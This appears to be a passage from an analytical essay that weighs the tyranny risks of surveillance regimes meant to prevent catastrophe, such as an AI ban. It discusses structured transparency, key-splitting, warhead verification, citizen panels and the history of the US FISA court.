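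He also misdescribes Bostrom's position. Reason reports that he named Bostrom among people who "argue for world government to stop science". Bostrom presented stronger policing and global governance as a way to let science continue safely, and left open whether they would be desirable overall. Bostrom's 2026 paper finds that, for people alive today, building superintelligence fairly soon would often be worth the risk.

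In their second essay on the Antichrist, Peter Thiel and Sam Wolfe describe him as a kindly administrator who uses the fear of disaster to justify sweeping powers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, observes that this figure looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies. The argument may serve Thiel's interests and still be correct. Lichtenberg's more serious complaint is that the theory ends debate, because nobody can discuss whether a rule is well designed with someone who thinks its supporters serve the Antichrist.

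Thiel's view also depends on AI being less important than its developers expect. He compared it to the internet in the late 1990s, which seems to underestimate it now that AI is speeding up AI research. If the danger is as small as he thinks, a ban would not be worthwhile even without any risk of tyranny, but if the danger is large, he still has to explain why tyranny would be the more likely disaster.

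### Repression that creates attackers

A regime might also increase the number of people who want to destroy civilization. Ćirković calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye watches Red Guards beat her father to death. She comes to despise humanity and later invites an alien civilization to invade Earth.

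Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization if they could. He fears a vicious circle in which governments expand surveillance to catch attackers, the surveillance becomes oppressive, and the oppression creates more attackers, who seem to justify still more surveillance. He suggests governments could break this circle by resisting totalitarian movements and persuading potential attackers to change their minds.

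His evidence is the novel and the work of scholars of totalitarianism, and he offers no data. Even the novel is mixed evidence on this point, because Ye's main ally is an American billionaire radicalized by extreme environmentalism in a free country. Aum Shinrikyo also arose in a democracy.

There is some evidence for the effect. In 2017 the United Nations Development Programme published interviews with 495 people who had voluntarily joined violent extremist groups in Africa. When asked what had finally made them join, 71 per cent named something the government had done, such as killing or arresting a relative or friend. But these people had joined armed groups with ordinary political or religious aims, and recruits have an obvious reason to blame the government. Killings and arrests also probably cause far more anger than surveillance cameras do.

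Even if repression creates attackers, surveillance could reduce the number of successful attacks. Suppose that 8,200 people each make one attempt and the police miss 10 per cent of the attempts, so 820 succeed. If much heavier surveillance cut the share missed to 1 per cent but doubled the number of attackers, 164 attempts would succeed. The number of attackers would have to grow more than tenfold for the heavier surveillance to increase the number of successful attacks.

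The calculation looks much less favourable if the regime later collapses, because the police would disappear while the 16,400 attackers remained. A regime that lasted 50 years and then fell could leave the world in more danger than before, especially if the banned technology had become easier to make by then.

Repression might also embitter the experts a regime depends on. Ye is dangerous because the army recruits her for her talent and puts her to work at a secret radio base. A restriction regime would likewise have to employ experts who understood the forbidden technology, and one embittered inspector might be a greater threat than a thousand angry citizens who did not know how to build it.

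### Comparing the dangers

Bostrom has a reply to those who fear that surveillance will lead to tyranny. If nobody builds a careful system in calm times, a frightened government may build a worse one after a disaster. Suppose a calm project has a probability *p* of ending in tyranny, a panicked one has a probability *q*, and the chance that a panic will happen is *s*. If the calm project reliably prevents the panicked one, it reduces the danger of tyranny when

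*p* < *s* × *q*

If *p* is 2 per cent and *q* is 10 per cent, Bostrom's reply holds only if the chance of a panic exceeds 20 per cent. More generally, it holds only if a panic is fairly likely and a careful system is much safer. A government might also respond to a disaster by removing the safeguards from the careful system, in which case building it early would have saved the government time without reducing the risk.

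The wider choice requires a comparison between the catastrophes that the regime prevents and the harm that it does. Let ΔC be the amount by which it reduces the probability of catastrophe, and ΔE the amount by which it increases the probability of an entrenched tyranny. Let B_C and B_E stand for how bad each outcome would be, and L for the other losses, such as chilled speech and delayed cures. The regime does more good than harm only if

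ΔC × B_C > ΔE × B_E + L

The table leaves out L and gives the largest increase in tyranny risk the regime could cause and still be worth having.

| Reduction in the risk of catastrophe | If tyranny is half as bad as the catastrophe | If they are equally bad | If tyranny is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.2 points | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |
| 1 percentage point | 2 points | 1 point | 0.1 points |
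| 5 percentage points | 10 points | 5 points | 0.5 points |

Which column applies depends on the catastrophe. 80,000 Hours thinks stable totalitarianism could be as bad as extinction or worse. But Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, and civilization might recover from that within a century or two. A tyranny that lasted for ever could easily be ten times as bad as that. People who would accept a serious risk of tyranny to prevent extinction should accept only a much smaller risk to prevent a disaster the world could recover from.

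Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. If a ban halved this, it would remove five percentage points of risk. If it also made stable totalitarianism ten times as likely as 80,000 Hours estimates, it would add just under three points. The ban would then pass the test, provided the two outcomes were equally bad and the other losses were small. Someone who put the risk from AI at 1 per cent would reach the opposite conclusion, because halving that risk would remove only half a point.

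Scher and colleagues think the ban they propose would make tyranny less likely, so ΔE would be negative. They admit that governments could abuse the ban's central control of AI infrastructure and its tracking of researchers. But they expect that without a ban, a private company would build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the company could control it, perhaps one to ten people would hold more power than anyone has ever had.

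This reply assumes that someone could control a superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues doubt. Suppose that, without a ban, there is a 50 per cent chance that a company builds superintelligence, a 10 per cent chance that the company can then control it, and a 50 per cent chance that the people in charge then use it to seize permanent power. The risk of tyranny by this route is 2.5 per cent, which would roughly cancel out the three percentage points that the ban added in the previous example. The reply is more persuasive to people who think alignment is easy, but they have less reason to want a ban.

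The length of the ban affects both sides of the inequality. If a regime adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of tyranny each year, the cumulative risk is about 1 per cent after ten years and 9.5 per cent after a hundred. A temporary ban on AI could remove much of the danger if researchers solved alignment while it lasted. A ban on a weapon that can never be made safe would protect people only while it lasted, and the risk of tyranny would continue throughout.

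## Could the enforcers be kept from abusing their powers?

How quickly the risk of tyranny builds up depends partly on what information a regime's officials can see and whose consent they need to see it. Some proposed restraints are technical and keep information from officials altogether. Others are laws and institutions, which governments have used for much longer, so there is a record of how well they work.

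### Revealing only a verdict

Bostrom hopes that structured transparency could make surveillance safer. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) sets out the theory. Such a system limits what each party can learn, when they can learn it and what they can do with it. A bomb-sniffing dog, for example, can show whether a bag contains a bomb without revealing what else is inside.

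Most inspection is much cruder. Anyone who receives information can copy it, and people often have to reveal far more than the inspector needs. A video that shows whether a suspect was in a room also shows everyone else who was there. A trusted third party could inspect the information on everyone's behalf, but then someone has to watch the third party, which Trask and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem.

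Suppose that an AI ban used a monitoring system that revealed only "violation" or "no violation". It could work in five steps, which correspond to the five components of structured transparency that they describe:

1. Sensors in a data centre record what the chips are doing, and sign the record so that inspectors can tell where it came from (input verification).
2. An agreed program examines the encrypted record inside sealed hardware, where nobody can read it (input privacy).
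3. The program releases its verdict and nothing else (output privacy).
4. An auditor confirms that the agreed program ran correctly, without seeing the record (output verification).
5. After a verdict of "violation", any four of seven independent keyholders can open the record together (flow governance).

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key like this in 1979. The key is the value at zero of a cubic curve, and each keyholder receives a different point on the curve. Four points determine a cubic, so any four keyholders can work out the key, but three learn nothing about it because their points are compatible with every possible key.

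Engineers have already built parts of such a system. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted similar sealed computing for confidential safety tests with Anthropic. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes equipping AI chips with mechanisms that would act as a trusted third party between rival states. For more complicated judgments, an AI model could read the sensitive material and report only its conclusion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that this would take one to four years to develop, and warned that such models would have to become much harder to trick.

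Limiting the system's output to a one-word verdict protects people only if officials cannot choose the question it answers. Thirty-three yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one person among 8.2 billion, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. Officials who could rewrite the program might have it report a "violation" whenever someone attended an opposition meeting, even with the encryption working perfectly. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They describe their tools as morally agnostic and say that one must always ask for whom the flow of information is ideal.

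### How many keys?

The number of keys needed to open a record determines whether a few corrupt keyholders can abuse the system or a few stubborn ones can obstruct it. The table assumes that each of the seven keyholders independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing in any genuine case.

| Keys needed | Chance that enough keyholders are corrupt to open any record | Chance that enough refuse to block a genuine case |
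|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.00001% |
| 2 | 15% | 0.0006% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 0.0006% | 15% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 52% |

The compromise of requiring four keys may not be reliable enough. If 8,200 people each plotted to destroy civilization, the keyholders would wrongly leave about 22 of their records closed. Getting the expected number below one would mean requiring only two keys, and the chance that corrupt keyholders could open any record would then rise to 15 per cent.

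Increasing the number of keyholders to 25, with a threshold of 13, would bring both chances below one in a million if the keyholders were independent. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that one government secretly controls 13 of them, the risk of abuse is at least 5 per cent.

The keyholders would also have to decide quickly. They could plausibly judge a few dozen suspicious data centres a year, but not 8.2 million false alarms a day from cameras worn around people's necks.

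### Proof without disclosure

Nuclear inspectors face a hard version of this problem. They want to confirm that a warhead is real before its owner dismantles it, but the owner cannot let them learn how it is built. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated a way to compare two objects without recording an image of either.

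Their method uses detectors in which neutrons produce visible bubbles. Suppose the two sides agree on a total of 1,000 bubbles per detector, and a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 600 in one of them. The owner secretly exposes that detector beforehand until it has 400. The inspector then places the object between a neutron source and the detectors. A genuine warhead adds 600 bubbles, so this detector, like every other, ends up with about 1,000, just as if nothing had been in the way. A fake that adds 700 bubbles brings the total to about 1,100, well outside the normal random variation of about 32.

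The owner might cheat by preparing detectors that match the fake. To prevent this, the inspector randomly assigns the sets of detectors to the objects. One object is a reference warhead that the inspector trusts, perhaps because it came from a deployed missile of the inspector's choice. With ten objects, and a test that wrongly passes a mismatch 10 per cent of the time, a cheating owner has up to a 19 per cent chance of escaping detection (1/10 + 0.1 × 9/10). Three independent rounds reduce this to 0.7 per cent. Cheating also risks revealing secrets, because mismatched detectors show part of an image.

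The experiment used aluminium and steel cubes. Ten years later, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, tested a related method on uranium. They built their device from about 500 ordinary electronic parts and no computer chips, so that both sides could X-ray each part or take it apart. The device shows only how many neutrons arrive in two agreed time windows. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations.

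Kowitt and colleagues used thin plates and have not yet tested the device on fakes with the wrong shape. They point out that no state has ever tried to confirm the dismantling of another's warheads under an arms control agreement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

Software can apply the same idea to records. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a "passport" for each warhead, a chain of encrypted entries that its owner updates whenever the warhead moves. A short mathematical proof shows, without revealing the warhead's location, that each change obeys the treaty. Developers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. But the proof covers only warheads in the owner's database, so it cannot detect one the owner never entered.

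These methods suit a precise question about a declared object. They would help much less in judging, for example, whether a man in a garage is preparing an attack, because there is no genuine example to compare him with and no formula that defines the crime.

### A jury of strangers

In Bostrom's scheme, panels of 100 random citizens would vote on anonymized footage, which would leave the judgment to people. Officials would find it hard to bribe a panel whose members change every time.

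But the ten votes he would require are a low threshold. Even if a panel forwarded an innocent scene only 2.8 per cent of the time, officials who submitted footage of the same dissident every day would have a better than even chance of seeing an unredacted version within a month. The panel would also reflect the public's prejudices. If 15 per cent of citizens found an unfamiliar religious ceremony suspicious, the chance of at least ten votes to forward it would be about 94 per cent.

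Raising the threshold to 20 votes would protect the worshippers much better, but the panel would then miss 46 per cent of real plots if each viewer had only a 20 per cent chance of recognizing one.

### Rules for the people in charge

A narrow mandate is the simplest legal restraint. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, and to resolve conflicts between states that could devastate civilization. But officials interpret their own mandates. The Patriot Act let the FBI demand records "relevant" to an investigation. In a 2013 article for the Cato Institute, Julian Sanchez explained how officials stretched this to cover every American's telephone records, on the grounds that some of them would probably be relevant to some investigation one day. Officials could stretch a mandate to look for "preparations for mass destruction" just as far.

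Officials find it harder to exceed their mandate if they need someone else's help. A telephone company that has to carry out each wiretap will notice if the number suddenly multiplies. Cato Unbound's *Rules and Architectures* (2014) reports that governments in six countries demanded direct access to Vodafone's network, which removed this check.

Rival states might watch each other more closely than a company would. If American and Chinese officials both had to approve every search, neither government could easily turn the system on the other's citizens. But each might let the other use it to spy on domestic dissidents in return for the same favour. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. Requiring consent guards against foreign overreach, but it also lets a government refuse any judge who seems likely to be strict.

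Whistleblowers can expose abuses that official overseers miss or tolerate. The rewards and asylum that Scher proposes for people who report secret AI projects could also go to inspectors who report their own agency. He also suggests that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that their organization is doing no forbidden research. Inspectors could sign similar statements that their agency is not abusing its powers. If each inspector independently had a 20 per cent chance of refusing to sign a false statement, five inspectors would all sign it 33 per cent of the time, but 20 would all sign it only 1 per cent of the time.

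In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the science fiction writer David Brin proposed letting the public watch officials. He imagined two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the footage, while in the other, any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Officials in the second city would probably behave better, but stalkers and employers could also use the cameras. A regime also could not open its monitoring stations to everyone if they held instructions for making a banned weapon.

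A milder form of public control already exists. According to the FAS, 15 American cities require officials to tell the public how they will use a surveillance technology before they decide to buy it, and Oakland has set up a privacy commission. The best time to intervene seems to be before the purchase, because a city can reject a camera more easily than it can remove a network of them.

### The American surveillance court

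The United States has tried several of these restraints on a real surveillance system. In 1978 Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to authorize and oversee spying under a law passed that year (CNN's *Spy Court Fast Facts* (2026) gives a short history). The court meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. From 1979 to 2012 its judges rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications, or about one in 3,100. The rejection rate understates their strictness, because they often demanded changes before ruling. The presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that 24.4 per cent of applications in the summer of 2013 had changed substantially after the court examined them.

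Even so, the court approved the bulk collection of telephone records. Each order expired after about 90 days, which gave the judges regular chances to stop the programme, but nobody was there to argue against it. Fourteen judges had approved it a total of 34 times by August 2013. The public saw an order only because Edward Snowden leaked one that June.

In 2015, Congress ended bulk collection, let the court appoint outside lawyers to challenge the government's arguments, and required the government to publish important rulings as far as secrecy allowed. The hardest recent test of these reforms is Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including messages they exchange with Americans. The court reviews the agencies' general procedures, which officials can authorize for up to a year at a time, according to the Congressional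 Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026).

By one measure, the reforms have worked very well. The FBI's searches of this data for information about Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and its agents followed the latest rules 98.5 per cent of the time. These figures, cited in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), come from a report by the PCLOB, the oversight board that earlier criticized the telephone programme. But the board fears that agents may now avoid some searches they should make.

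The Brennan Center, a law institute that campaigns for limits on surveillance, replies that nobody audited the searches agents made with one filtering tool, so the compliance rate may be too high. The board is also less independent than it was, because President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving only one member.

On 17 March 2026 the court renewed the programme, but the judge raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The ruling is secret, but Senator Ron Wyden wrote to colleagues that it describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights, and that the administration had refused a request from the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee to publish it by 15 May (Wyden 2026).

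The legal deadline for declassifying the ruling passed in September, Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. At the end of October, Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the government of breaking the law to hide its misconduct. A year earlier, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies (ODNI, 2025) had published the court's previous March ruling by 12 September.

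The expiry date of Section 702 also limited surveillance less than one might expect. In June 2026, attempts in Congress to extend the law failed just before it was due to lapse, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). But collection could continue until the court's yearly approval ran out, possibly until March 2027, according to McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). Agencies can also avoid the court by buying data. In an April speech in the Congressional Record (2026), a senator complained that the FBI was buying Americans' location data, which it would need a warrant to demand from companies.

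The court found the problems of 2026, so secret oversight can detect misuse. It has been much worse at making the government disclose misuse. Reformers could still respond because the United States has elections, newspapers and senators who can read classified rulings, but a worldwide regime might have none of these.

### Building the system early and leaving it off

Bostrom's possible answer to very short warning times, building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, might also prevent most abuse.

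A surveillance system that could start within hours would need a camera already in every home or around every person's neck, because factories making ten million of Bostrom's wearable cameras a day would take 820 days to equip everyone.

Sanchez had warned about this in his Cato Institute article. He imagined compulsory cameras in people's homes, which officials switched on only with a warrant and used lawfully for many years. He argued that the system would still be hard to dismantle and would be "too potent a tool of control" if it fell into the hands of people moved by panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgment. Salon ran this argument under the headline *Turnkey totalitarianism* in 2013, a year after the former NSA official William Binney spoke of a "turnkey totalitarian state". Bostrom quotes Sanchez's warning and accepts that building such a system is risky "even if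 one does not intend for the key to be turned".

The need for speed also weakens the other safeguards. If an attack may be hours away, judges and keyholders have no time to hear both sides. They must trust whoever reports the emergency, and a would-be tyrant could invent one. It would help if the system switched itself off after a week unless the keyholders renewed their consent, but the 34 approvals of the telephone programme suggest that renewals easily become routine.

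A system that is usually off would also be hard to test. Bostrom notes that some flaws may appear only after a period of normal operation, which a standby system would never have. He adds that even a well-run system might inspire other governments to copy it without the safeguards.

Suppose a standby system has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of falling into the wrong hands, and a 0.1 per cent chance each year of preventing a catastrophe that nothing else could. Over 50 years, the chances rise to about 22 per cent and 5 per cent. The system would then be worth building only if the catastrophe were at least four and a half times as bad as the resulting tyranny. Both yearly figures are invented, and a tenfold change in either would alter the conclusion.

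Governments could prepare narrower emergency powers with much less risk of abuse. For example, they could arrange for every DNA synthesis company to stop shipping a newly dangerous sequence within an hour. This would give a future dictator very little power, though it wouldn't stop someone from making a weapon out of household materials.

### An authority without rivals

In The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, Max Borders objects that there is "no way to regulate the regulators". He cites Edmund Burke's observation that people appoint governors to protect them from each other, then need protection from the governors. Borders would rather reduce the number of people willing to use violence. He admits that some risk would remain, so this does not answer Bostrom's worry about weapons that a single attacker could use. Burke's problem is still the right one to raise about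 a world government or a single dominant power.

Nearly all the restraints depend on someone the authority cannot reach. Snowden met reporters in Hong Kong and then received asylum in Russia, but under a world government he would have had nowhere to go. Judges have no soldiers to enforce their rulings, and keyholders can refuse only while they are safe from arrest. If an authority had a 60 per cent chance of intimidating each keyholder, it would have a 71 per cent chance of obtaining at least four of seven keys. Adding keyholders would increase that chance, to 85 per cent with 25 keyholders and a threshold of 13. Requiring all seven keys would reduce it to 3 per cent, but then one timid or stubborn keyholder could block a genuine case.

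Technical restraints are more reliable in one respect, because nobody can misuse information that was never collected. The warhead test that Philippe and colleagues designed, for example, never records the secret information. This keeps officials who later become abusive from exploiting old records, but it doesn't stop them from collecting new information. An authority that controlled the factories could order new sensors without the encryption and ban the old ones.

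Such an authority might still need soldiers, engineers and clerks who could refuse an order. Dependence on such people is probably the strongest restraint on most governments today, and the loyal AI enforcers that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe would remove it. The alternative is to leave several states with their own armies, so that no authority ever lacks rivals. A treaty between the United States and China would do this automatically. But any state strong enough to restrain the enforcers may also be able to break the ban.
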